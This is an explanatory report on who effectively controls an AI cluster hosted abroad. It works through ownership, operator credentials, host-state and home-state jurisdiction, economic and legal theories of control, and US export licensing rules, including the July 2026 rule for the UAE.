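# Who controls an AI cluster hosted abroad: owners, operators, host states and access rights

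## The parties to an AI cluster abroad and what each supplies

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips at one site, networked so that they can work on the same job. AI developers use clusters to build models and then to run them for customers. Most of the large sites in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles partly from satellite images, are in the United States. Others are being built in the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere, where local firms and governments typically provide the land, the electricity and much of the money, American companies provide the chips, and an American cloud company may run the machines for customers from several countries. It is harder to say who controls a cluster abroad than who controls a data centre that one company owns and runs in its own country, because ownership, daily operation, use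 and legal authority lie with different parties.

### What a cluster consists of

A cluster first needs land and electricity. Epoch AI argues in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that power largely determines where companies build. A typical site has buildings, a substation that connects them to the grid, and diesel generators in case the grid fails. Some sites also generate power with their own natural gas turbines.

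Inside, the chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a standard rack, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which air cannot carry away fast enough. Instead, a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. Damage to the cooling, a transformer or the generators can take a large cluster offline, as the think tank Brookings points out in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

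Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Nvidia, the leading vendor, designs its chips and pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, software that lets a programmer use thousands of chips in parallel. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), published by the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, describes CUDA as the de facto standard for AI work. A cluster owner therefore still depends on its chip vendor for software and spare parts after delivery.

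Cables and switches connect the chips within a rack and the racks to one another, and fibre connects the site to the outside world. Customers work over that fibre and seldom need to enter the building. They deal with the control plane, the software an operator uses to start, stop, allocate and monitor machines. If a customer asks for a thousand chips, the control plane finds and assigns them, meters their use and takes them back when the job ends.

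The last layer consists of models and data. An AI model is, for practical purposes, its weights (the numbers produced by training) and the code that runs them. Weights are files, so anyone who copies them has the model. Brookings counts them among the high-value assets inside an AI data centre, along with the chips, proprietary software and training data. These assets may belong to different companies, and some are much easier to take than others. Someone would need trucks and a good deal of time to remove the racks, but could copy the weights over the network.

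### Training and inference

Training, one of the two main kinds of work that clusters do, produces a model. The chips process very large quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights as they go. Thousands of chips share the task and must exchange results constantly, so one slow or broken part can hold up the rest. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the regulatory role of cloud companies, Heim, Fist and colleagues noted that training large models with the technology of the time required chips in one physical place. Epoch AI expects, without much confidence, that companies will keep to that pattern in the near term.

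Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. For inference, an operator can load copies of the same model onto many separate groups of chips, in one building or on several continents. If one group fails, another with spare capacity can take over its customers.

Developers can place training almost anywhere with enough electricity before they build a cluster, but a large training run is harder to move than inference once it depends on a particular site. Brookings, considering where to build, describes training as far less dependent on location because nobody is waiting for an answer. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey by a network engineer, rates training as the least portable workload. A large run can move only to another cluster of similar size and design, and few of those stand idle, while inference can be moved in small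 pieces. The same chips can usually do either kind of work, and an operator can divide a site between them, so a site now called a "training cluster" may be used differently next year.

### Who supplies what

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute provider" for a company that houses chips, supplies them with power, cooling and connectivity, and sells remote access. In the United States a single cloud company often does all of this, but abroad several parties tend to split the work.

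The *host state* is the country where the cluster is located. It grants permits, usually regulates or owns the grid, and provides courts, police and any military protection the site has. Military protection mattered in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The *site owner* is the company, often a local firm with state backing, that owns the land, building and power supply.

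The *chip owner* is whoever bought the machines, which may be the site owner, the operator, a customer or a company that exists only to raise the finance. The distinction between chip owner and site owner matters because most of the money goes on chips. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating costs, servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of the $38 billion needed for each gigawatt of computing equipment. Land, buildings and utility works make up the rest.

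The *operator* is the company whose staff and software run the machines day to day. A *tenant* rents computing capacity in the cluster. Many AI developers are tenants, since building a large cluster costs more up front than most of them can or want to pay. The *chip vendor* designs and sells the chips and updates their software.

Finally, the *home state* is the state where the operator or the chip vendor has its headquarters, most often the United States. It supplies legal permission, mainly through export licences. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* defines an export licence as a government document that authorises a specific export transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, sets out its licensing rules in *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties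 described in the application, may carry conditions, and can be revoked without notice. The recipient may not resell or transfer the goods unless the applicant asked for that from the start.

Most American exports need no licence, but advanced AI chips may need one, depending on the destination and the buyer. The Bureau currently enforces the requirement for exports to certain groups of countries, and to companies anywhere whose parent is in one of a shorter list of countries. In July 2026 it exempted United Arab Emirates government agencies and a list of approved companies, including some American AI firms, but kept the requirement for every other buyer in the country (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

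Stargate Norway, a project near the Arctic town of Narvik, shows how these roles can be divided. Under the plan OpenAI announced in 2025, a joint venture between the infrastructure company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would own the site in equal shares. Nscale, which is based in London, would also build and operate it, as Global Construction Review reported in *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive 'Stargate' datacentre in Norway*. Nvidia would supply the chips, and OpenAI would be an early tenant. Norway would be the host state, Britain the operator's home state, and the United States the home state of both the chip vendor and the tenant. Outsiders often cannot identify all of these parties. Epoch AI says that it sometimes does not know who uses a data centre it has otherwise analysed in full, because the rental agreements are secret.

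### Why build abroad

Electricity is the usual explanation for building AI clusters abroad, but judged by total generating capacity, the United States should be among the easiest places to build. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and about 90% of Britain's.

The difficulty is getting power to a particular site by a particular date. Brookings describes years-long waits for grid connections in some parts of the United States, slow permits, shortages of equipment and skilled labour, and local opposition that has led some counties to suspend new construction. Other governments offer plentiful energy, quick permits and subsidies, but Brookings also notes that the United States has one of the fastest times to power in the world. Speed is therefore a reason to build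 in a few well-prepared places abroad, but a weak reason to build abroad in general. Even in those places, AI clusters can add heavily to power demand. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, writes that the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes the Stargate UAE cluster, could at full capacity use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

Capital is a second reason. Several leading AI developers depend on private investors, and the sovereign wealth funds of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have money to invest. Such investors often want infrastructure built at home in return, and official plans reflect that. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described a consortium of American partners led by G42, the UAE's national AI company.

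Closeness to users is the weakest of the common reasons for hosting a cluster abroad, at least for text. Brookings argues that inference near the user improves performance and saves bandwidth. But Epoch AI calculates that a signal in fibre, travelling about 200,000 kilometres a second, takes 12.5 milliseconds to cover the roughly 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York and about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo. A model that writes 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so the distance adds little to the wait. Distance matters more for self-driving vehicles or AI-driven video games, which need responses within fractions of a second. Many governments also want computing capacity on their own soil for reasons unrelated to delay.

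### A hypothetical cluster

Real contracts are mostly secret, so this section uses an invented example whose terms are all known. The cluster has 100 megawatts of computing equipment and about 50,000 chips, and it is in a country for which the United States requires export licences.

The chip count assumes about 2 kilowatts per chip, a common rule of thumb. *How to Build an AI Data Center* (Institute for Progress, 2024) puts a 72-chip GB200 rack at 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for the switches and other machines outside the servers, which gives 1.9 kilowatts per chip and room for roughly 52,000 chips. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20 to 40%, so the site would draw 120 to 140 megawatts from the grid, or 2.3 to 2.7 kilowatts per chip. The rule of thumb therefore holds for the computing equipment but is somewhat low for the whole site. The Norwegian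 plan, with 230 megawatts for 100,000 chips, comes to 2.3 kilowatts per chip.

Newer chips need more power. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts for the same 72 chips, according to the industry site Hashrate Index, so 100 megawatts would supply only about 27,000 to 33,000 chips. The hypothetical cluster therefore contains the older GB200 chips.

The site is modest by the standards of late 2026. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, which Amazon and Anthropic have in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about ten times the power. At Epoch AI's rates, the smaller site would still cost about $3.8 billion to build. Epoch AI's model of annual costs, which spreads the purchase of the equipment over its working life, implies about $850 million a year, but this figure is a rough guide because the model describes an American site ten times as large.

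| Role | In the hypothetical cluster | What it puts in |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | The country where the cluster stands | Permits, grid access, law, physical protection |
| Site owner and chip owner | A state-backed local firm | About $1.2 billion for the site and $2.6 billion for servers and network |
| Operator | A US cloud company with a ten-year contract | Staff and the control plane |
| Main tenant | A US AI lab | Rent for two thirds of the capacity (about 33,000 chips), its model weights and its data |
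| Other tenants | Local government bodies and firms | Rent for one third (about 17,000 chips) and their own data |
| Chip vendor | A US chip designer | Chips, software, spare parts |
| Home state | The United States | The export licence |

If the rents only covered the annual cost, the lab would pay about $570 million a year and the local tenants about $280 million. The ten-year contract is likely to outlast the chips, since Epoch AI tests lifespans of three to seven years in its cost model. The local firm will probably want new chips before the contract ends, and it will need a new licence for them.

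This arrangement causes difficulty only when the parties want different things. For example, the US government might order the cloud company to stop serving the local government, or the host state might tell the local firm to give a ministry the chips that the lab is renting. The local firm owns the machines, the cloud company has the software that runs them, and each can point to a government that backs its position, so it may be unclear who would prevail.

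## What effective control means

Effective control is the ability to decide what happens to a cluster even when another party objects. While all parties agree, the cluster runs in much the same way whoever controls it, so an outsider watching it learns little about who has control.

Ownership is a set of legal rights over land, buildings or machines. An owner can sign away much of its control in an operating contract, or lose it to someone who seizes the site by force or has the passwords. Jurisdiction is a government's legal claim to make and enforce rules for a person, place or activity. The host state can claim it because the cluster is on its territory, and the home state because the operator is one of its companies. These claims often overlap. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, found American operators behind about half of the investment in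 the foreign data centres they surveyed. They point out that a government that claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it. Whether it can compel access to data or restrict the use of the chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

Governments can also separate jurisdiction from location. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", in which foreign governments and firms would keep their data under their own national laws wherever the machines are, though local police could still enter the building.

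Influence is the ability to affect someone else's decision. A large tenant that threatens to leave has influence over the operator, but it has to wait for the operator to act. Influence is harder to distinguish from control when one party reliably obeys another. If the American cloud company always carries out the US government's lawful orders, the government indirectly has whatever control the company has, for as long as the company obeys and can still reach the machines.

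Several parties can share control of a cluster. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that policymakers lack a language for "partial sovereignty", in which a country controls some layers of its AI systems and depends on foreigners for others. It considers the choice between fully sovereign and fully open systems a false one. *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), argues that who paid for the building matters less than who controls access, sets prices and governs the data, especially once the two parties' interests diverge.

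### Decisions that a contract leaves open

Economists faced a version of this problem when they asked why one company buys another instead of signing a contract with it. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract can cover every eventuality. It divides rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract assigns, and residual rights, which cover everything else, and it defines the owner as whoever holds the residual rights. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies from a printer and then wants more. If the contract doesn't provide for another print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

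In Grossman and Hart's model, two firms sign a contract and then make investments that are worth more inside the relationship than outside it. The firms learn only later which production decisions matter. The owner of each asset makes those decisions unless the firms renegotiate, which Grossman and Hart assume they can do without cost.

Suppose that in the fourth year of the hypothetical contract the cloud company wants extra cooling, which the contract does not cover. The work would be worth $50 million to the cloud company and would cost $20 million. Since both sides can gain, the work goes ahead whoever owns the site, but ownership determines how they divide the $30 million gain. The local firm owns the site and can refuse, so it recovers its costs and takes a share of the gain, $15 million if they split it evenly. If the cloud company owned the site, it would pay for the work and keep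 all $30 million. A cloud company that expects to share such gains because the local firm holds the residual rights will invest less at the outset in anything useful only at this site, such as training local engineers.

The owner of one asset does not necessarily hold the residual rights over the others. Hart notes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that splitting these rights between several owners is sometimes more efficient. The hypothetical cluster has such a split: the local firm owns the chips, the cloud company owns the control plane, and the lab owns its model weights. If the contract does not say what happens to idle chips, the local firm can claim them as their owner, but it cannot use the cloud company's software to run them.

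Grossman and Hart come close to defining ownership as the power to exercise control. They allow for exceptions, because an owner may have given some rights away, and a government or another party may have taken others by force. These exceptions rarely matter for a printer whose press stands in his own workshop, but they may be the main thing to find out about a cluster abroad. The theory identifies the party with the right to decide, provided that courts enforce its rights, but it doesn't establish whether that party can exercise control in practice.

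### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

Information produces the gap. In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start. Each can spend effort to learn them. A superior who learns the payoffs picks the project she likes best. If she does not, and the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal for fear of choosing something worse. Her expected payoff is

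E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of her effort

where E is the probability that she becomes informed, e is the probability that he does, B is her profit from her own favourite project, and α, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well his favourite serves her. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e.

The local firm can be modelled as the superior and the cloud company as its subordinate. If the local firm understands one allocation decision in ten and the cloud company nine in ten, the cloud company gets its way whenever it understands a decision and the local firm doesn't. That happens in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases, although the local firm could overrule it every time. Aghion and Tirole show that the subordinate gains real authority when the superior has too much to supervise, when decisions are urgent,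 and when several superiors must agree before they intervene. All of these are plausible at a cluster, where failures need a response within minutes and the local firm may have to consult a ministry first. Closer supervision also means overruling the subordinate more often, which gives it less reason to look for good projects, so an owner may sensibly choose to stay uninformed.

Aghion and Tirole's theory accounts well for an operator's better knowledge, but it assumes that a superior can always reverse a decision once she is informed. The local firm may know exactly which job it wants to stop and still have no login that would let it do so. An operator's real authority therefore rests on credentials as well as information, and an owner that hires good engineers also needs the access to act on what they tell it.

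### "Control" in law

Lawyers define control to answer particular questions, and a cluster raises somewhat different ones. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign deals involving American businesses, and many of its reviews depend on whether a foreign party would gain control. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, "whether or not exercised", through shares, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements. These matters include closing or relocating facilities, ending significant contracts and setting policy on confidential technical information.

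The examples attached to the rule show that the size of a shareholding does not by itself determine control. An investor with 7% of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as a veto on selling all the company's assets. Several parties can have control at once. A general partner with 2% of a fund has sole control if it alone makes the important decisions. But if the two other partners, with 49% each, can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control.

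Under the rule, a power counts even if nobody has used it, and more than one party can hold it. Both features carry over to a cluster. The low threshold suits a committee that wants to examine doubtful deals, but it does not help predict who would win a dispute among three controllers. The rule covers control of companies, but a shareholder who controls the local firm may still be unable to log in to the cluster's control plane.

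The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a much stricter test when Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. To hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred (ICJ, 1986). The court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one contra force, the FDN. A committee of the US Congress had concluded in 1983 that Washington could control the contras only by stopping the aid. The court accepted that such dependence created a potential for control, but it wanted evidence that the United States had used that potential. It also noted that the contras had remained active after Congress stopped authorising military aid in October 1984.

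The court set a high standard because it was deciding whether to hold one party responsible for another's acts. Determining who could stop a training run tomorrow does not require that level of proof. However, the court's focus on particular operations still applies to AI clusters, as does its treatment of supply. A chip vendor or home state that can withhold future deliveries has a potential for control, but the recipient can keep using what it already has, as the contras did.

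Under the law of military occupation, whether a territory is occupied depends on who actually governs it, whatever the parties claim. The Hague Regulations of 1907 define occupied territory as territory "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". Ferraro (2012), in *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law*, derives three conditions from this: foreign forces are present without consent, they can exercise authority in place of the local government, and the local government cannot exercise its own. An occupier does not need troops everywhere in the territory if it can send them within a reasonable time. But Ferraro argues that the ability to invade is not enough, since otherwise every strong state would count as the occupier of its weaker neighbours.

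The ICJ has since relaxed the requirement that a state's forces be present in the territory. In its 2024 and 2025 advisory opinions on Israel and Gaza, the court held that after withdrawing its forces in 2005, Israel kept obligations in proportion to the control it retained, such as control over borders and the movement of goods. The international lawyer Robert Kolb concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Of Evolving Belligerent Occupation Law* (2026) that the law now recognises control over activities alongside control over territory.

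The idea of effective control fits a cluster well where it allows for degrees of control, applies to particular activities, and considers what a party can do within a reasonable time. But a foreign operator differs from an occupier because the host has consented to its presence. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Contemporary challenges to IHL* describes occupation as "unconsented-to effective control". The operator also does not displace the host's government, which still polices the road outside and usually the building too.

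### Six powers over a cluster

Control of a cluster means control over six activities. *Using* the cluster means running one's own work on its chips. *Observing* it means seeing who runs what, from the size and timing of jobs to the data itself. *Excluding* others means keeping them off the chips, by cancelling an account or locking a gate. *Directing capacity* means deciding how many chips each job gets and which job waits. *Removing the chips* means taking them away to run elsewhere. *Sustaining operation* means keeping the cluster supplied with electricity, cooling, repairs, software updates and, eventually, new chips.

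Different parties can hold different powers over a cluster. A tenant uses the chips without seeing what other tenants do, and a grid company can shut everyone out but cannot run jobs itself. Usually no single party can keep the cluster running alone, although several can stop it by withholding what they provide.

Who holds control also depends on the time available. Within hours, parties can use only what they already have, such as passwords, keys and circuit breakers. Over months, they can go to court, send in police, hire other engineers or install other software. Over years, contracts end, chips wear out, and the parties need new licences or can build elsewhere. As an indication of how long a substitute takes, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre, the size of the hypothetical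 cluster, took an average of about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States.

Assume that the cloud company holds all the credentials for the control plane in the hypothetical cluster, that the local firm's technicians run the power and cooling, and that the chip vendor cannot disable the chips from a distance. Each power then falls to these parties:

| Power | Within hours | Within months | Within years |
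|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The lab and the local tenants, through accounts with the cloud company | The same tenants, or others if the local firm replaces the operator | Tenants that the local firm accepts, on chips that the United States licenses |
| Observe | The cloud company; each tenant sees its own work | The cloud company, and a government that can compel it or send inspectors | The next operator, and governments with authority over it |
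| Exclude others | The cloud company, one tenant at a time; the local firm and host state, by cutting power | Also the host state, by police or court order, and the home state, by orders to the cloud company | The local firm, when it renews contracts; the home state, by refusing licences |
| Direct capacity | The cloud company | The cloud company, or the local firm with a new control plane | The local firm, through its choice of operator |
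| Remove the chips | Nobody, beyond a few | The local firm or the host state | The local firm, though the chips are ageing |
| Sustain operation | The cloud company and the local firm together | The same two, with the vendor's parts and software | All of them, with a new export licence |

Some entries depend heavily on the equipment. Brookings notes that thieves could smuggle standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 much more easily than the far larger Cerebras WSE-3. The hypothetical cluster's chips are in liquid-cooled racks, so whoever took them would also need a suitable building.

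The entries also suggest how the two imagined disputes over this cluster would go. If Washington orders the cloud company to stop serving the host government, the company can close the accounts within hours. The local firm owns all 17,000 chips that the local tenants rent, but it cannot restore the service. Over the following months it could remove the cloud company, wipe the machines and install another control plane, if it can find the engineers. The advantage would then shift back towards Washington as the chips age, if the United States still requires a licence for their replacements.

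A home state can give up part of its control over exported chips before the chips wear out. According to Just Security, the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in November 2025, subject to security and reporting requirements. After the July 2026 exemption for approved buyers in the UAE, the licence conditions that had limited Chinese customers' remote access to data centres there no longer applied.

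If the host state instead tells the local firm to give a ministry the 33,000 chips that the American lab rents, the firm cannot do so within hours, because only the cloud company can reassign them. The firm can cut the power, but that may also shut down the ministry's own chips unless they are on separate circuits. The host state could send police to the control room, but this will achieve little if the people with the passwords work in another country. Given months, the state could take the machines and run them without the cloud company, though probably less well.

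### Does the ability to switch a cluster off amount to control?

A simpler answer would make the table unnecessary: whoever can switch a cluster off controls it. The reasoning behind it has five steps.

1. A party that can switch a cluster off can decide whether it runs.
2. Nobody can use a cluster that does not run.
3. The party with the switch can therefore set the terms on which everybody else uses the cluster.
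4. A party that sets those terms decides what happens to the cluster.
5. So whoever can switch the cluster off controls it.

American investment law gives the idea some support, since it treats an investor with a small stake as having control if that investor has the right to terminate the company's main contracts. The idea also explains why a tenant that has paid in full may still worry about the operator.

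However, too many parties can switch a cluster off. At the hypothetical site, the cloud company can do it through the control plane, the local firm at the substation, and the host state through the grid or the police. Outsiders can too. Fortune (2026) reported that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in March 2026, including one in Bahrain that was damaged when a drone landed nearby. At an Amazon site in the UAE, emergency crews reportedly turned off the power and the generators to contain a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. If the ability to switch off a cluster amounted to control, Amazon, Iran and the local fire service would all have controlled these data centres.

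A defender could accept that conclusion and say that all of them had control, as American law allows for three partners in a fund. But then "control" no longer helps to settle whose decision takes effect. The defender could instead rule out destructive means and require a switch that its holder can turn back on. This excludes Iran, and probably the fire service, but leaves the cloud company, the local firm and the host state. Each of them can stop the others from using the cluster, but none can run it alone. The third step therefore overstates what a veto gives its holder when others have one too.

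The argument is also weak where it moves from stopping a cluster to using it, because someone can do the first without being able to do the second. Iran obtained no computing capacity from the sites it hit. The Times of Israel reported in *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* that by September 2026 Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three UAE zones, so the strikes had taken that capacity away from everyone. A local firm that cuts the power to a cluster likewise gains no capacity to run a model.

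The cloud company's ability to cut off access is more useful because it is selective. The company can suspend the lab's access, leave the local tenants running, and reverse the decision an hour later. It can also give the lab's chips to another customer, which amounts to deciding who uses the capacity. But it cannot make the lab train a particular model, and it would need the lab's weights to run the lab's models itself.

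Finally, a threat may cost too much to carry out. If the hypothetical cluster earns about $850 million a year in rent, shutting it down completely would lose about $2.3 million a day, while most of the cost of the chips would continue. The local firm would bear much of that loss, and its tenants know this, so they may not believe the threat. A cloud company that suspends one tenant loses less rent but gives every other customer a reason to leave.

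A threat to close the site also weakens once tenants can move elsewhere. After the first damage in Bahrain in March, Amazon advised its customers there to move their work to other regions. Most had done so before a second zone failed in April and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable. A threat to close the site at that point would have affected few customers, though those who had not moved their data lost access to it.

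## Ownership and a company's nationality

In the hypothetical cluster, a state-backed local firm owns both the site and the chips. Ownership affects control by giving owners votes and claims that courts can enforce, and by helping governments decide a company's nationality. American export rules treat companies differently by nationality, so ownership can determine whether a company gets advanced chips.

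### What owners can do

The site of a cluster, its chips, the operating company and that company's parent may all have different owners. A property company might own the building while a finance company owns the chips, which its lenders can claim if it stops paying. The law also treats a company as separate from its shareholders, so even if a sovereign wealth fund holds every share in the local firm, the firm still owns the chips. To move any of the chips, the fund has to persuade the firm's directors or replace them.

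A shareholder with more than half of a company's votes can usually replace the directors, and through them choose the managers, the operator and any eventual buyer of the business. Smaller shareholders rely on rights they have negotiated. If two shareholders each own half, as Nscale and Aker planned for the Stargate Norway site, neither can outvote the other.

A board seat brings one vote, and in most legal systems the director must act for the company, even if an investor appointed them. The seat's main value to the investor is often information about budgets, customers and contracts. An investor that wants to check how the company uses the investor's technology needs further rights, such as audit rights. Microsoft obtained both audit rights and a seat on G42's board, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

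A state shareholder has the same votes as a private one, but it also writes the laws and issues the permits. Some governments take a "golden share", which typically carries a veto over particular decisions. The US government obtained one in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel, according to an EnterpriseAM article on G42. A government can also influence a company through an individual. Fortune (2023) described Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, as G42's chair and controlling shareholder. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, also holds shares, but counting only the state funds' shares would miss Sheikh Tahnoun's more important connection to the government.

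### Four tests of nationality

Governments mainly use four facts to decide a company's nationality: the country under whose law it is incorporated, where its headquarters is, where its ultimate parent's headquarters is, and who its majority owner is. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of subsidiaries.

All four tests have weaknesses. A founder can incorporate a company in many foreign countries within days, without sending anyone there. A headquarters usually has real managers in it, but a company can move them. The ultimate-parent test traces a chain of subsidiaries up to the last company, but not to any person who owns that company. The majority-owner test can identify that person, but it depends on an accurate share register and can't classify a joint venture split equally between two owners.

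The table shows how the tests apply to five companies. Jupiter Systems is a Californian supplier of video equipment, Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker, and Megaspeed is a Singapore firm that rents out Nvidia chips.

| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Ultimate parent | Majority or controlling owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A UAE subsidiary of Microsoft | UAE | UAE | Microsoft (US) | Microsoft (US) |
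| Jupiter Systems in 2025 | US | US | Suirui (China) | Suirui (China) |
| Nexperia in 2025 | Netherlands | Netherlands | Wingtech (China) | Wingtech (China) |
| Megaspeed | Singapore | Singapore | Swiftdata (Singapore) | Unclear beyond Swiftdata |
| G42 | UAE | UAE | G42's own holding company (UAE) | Sheikh Tahnoun (UAE) |

Under American export rules, the headquarters of either a company or its ultimate parent is often enough to determine the company's nationality. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, no licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the parties meet reporting requirements. A company like Jupiter would count as American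 under this test because of its headquarters, but a similar test would also count it as Chinese because of its parent.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

A test that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in November 2023 would cover Jupiter's parent. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever the company itself was located, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters was in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. In January 2025 the Bureau moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the scheme.

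Exporters then asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that they still needed a licence and had needed one all along. In June the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) clarified that the requirement also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

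While exporters were in doubt, some Chinese AI firms bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reports that a single source told the South China Morning Post the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands, so the figure is rough. The May guidance did not, "until further notice", require bona fide data centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they already had. A company's nationality therefore affected what it could buy next, but the company could keep the chips it had already installed.

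Another American rule is based on share ownership rather than headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List names companies that exporters generally may not supply with American goods without a licence, which the Bureau usually refuses. A rule announced in the Bureau's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) would apply the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The Bureau chose the threshold to match long-standing Treasury practice, according to the Federal Register (2025).

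The threshold can give odd results in a chain of companies. Suppose a listed company, A, owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C. A's economic interest in C is only 25%, but the rule covers C because it already covers B. If A instead owns 49% of B, and B owns all of C, A's interest in C rises to 49%, yet the rule covers neither B nor C automatically, though exporters would have to investigate further because the Bureau treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year, to 9 November 2026, six weeks after introducing it.

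### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The tests described so far mostly keep chips away from companies of certain nationalities. The July 2026 rule for the UAE instead uses a list of approved recipients. An exporter may send advanced chips there without a licence only if the list includes every end user and the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally takes delivery. The purchaser need not be listed, so in principle an unlisted fund could pay for chips that a listed company receives and uses.

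The Federal Register text divides the approved recipients into three groups, one of which is UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. The approval excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors, so a ministry may receive chips without a licence but a company owned by the same government may not. If the hypothetical cluster were in the UAE, its state-backed local firm would not qualify as a government agency.

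Another group, G42 and its cloud company Core42, is approved only for advanced chips. The remaining group consists of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. These American companies and the government agencies may also use a broader exemption from licensing, which covers items such as thermal cameras for guarding a data centre. The Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX is in none of the groups, but the Bureau has announced that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the fund.

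Being American does not by itself put a company on the list. Anthropic, for instance, was not among the eight companies listed when the Bureau published the rule. An unlisted American company must request approval, just as an Emirati one must. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The listing was still a large gain for G42. In October 2025, Washington had approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, and G42 had to argue that it could safely own such chips itself.

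### What "U.S. companies" might mean

The approval of G42 and Core42 is temporary. In the explanatory part of the rule, the Bureau gives the two companies until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies"; otherwise they must seek fresh authorisation to stay on the list. In the binding text, a note beneath the table of approved companies ends their authorisation automatically on that date unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise, and does not mention nationality. On a strict reading, G42 could become American and still lose its approval if the Bureau did nothing, or stay Emirati and keep its approval if the Bureau extended it.

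Summaries tend to merge the two passages. For example, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, states that eligibility will expire if the companies do not become American by 10 April.

The rule does not define "U.S. company". June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), points out that becoming one could mean moving the headquarters to the United States, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously.

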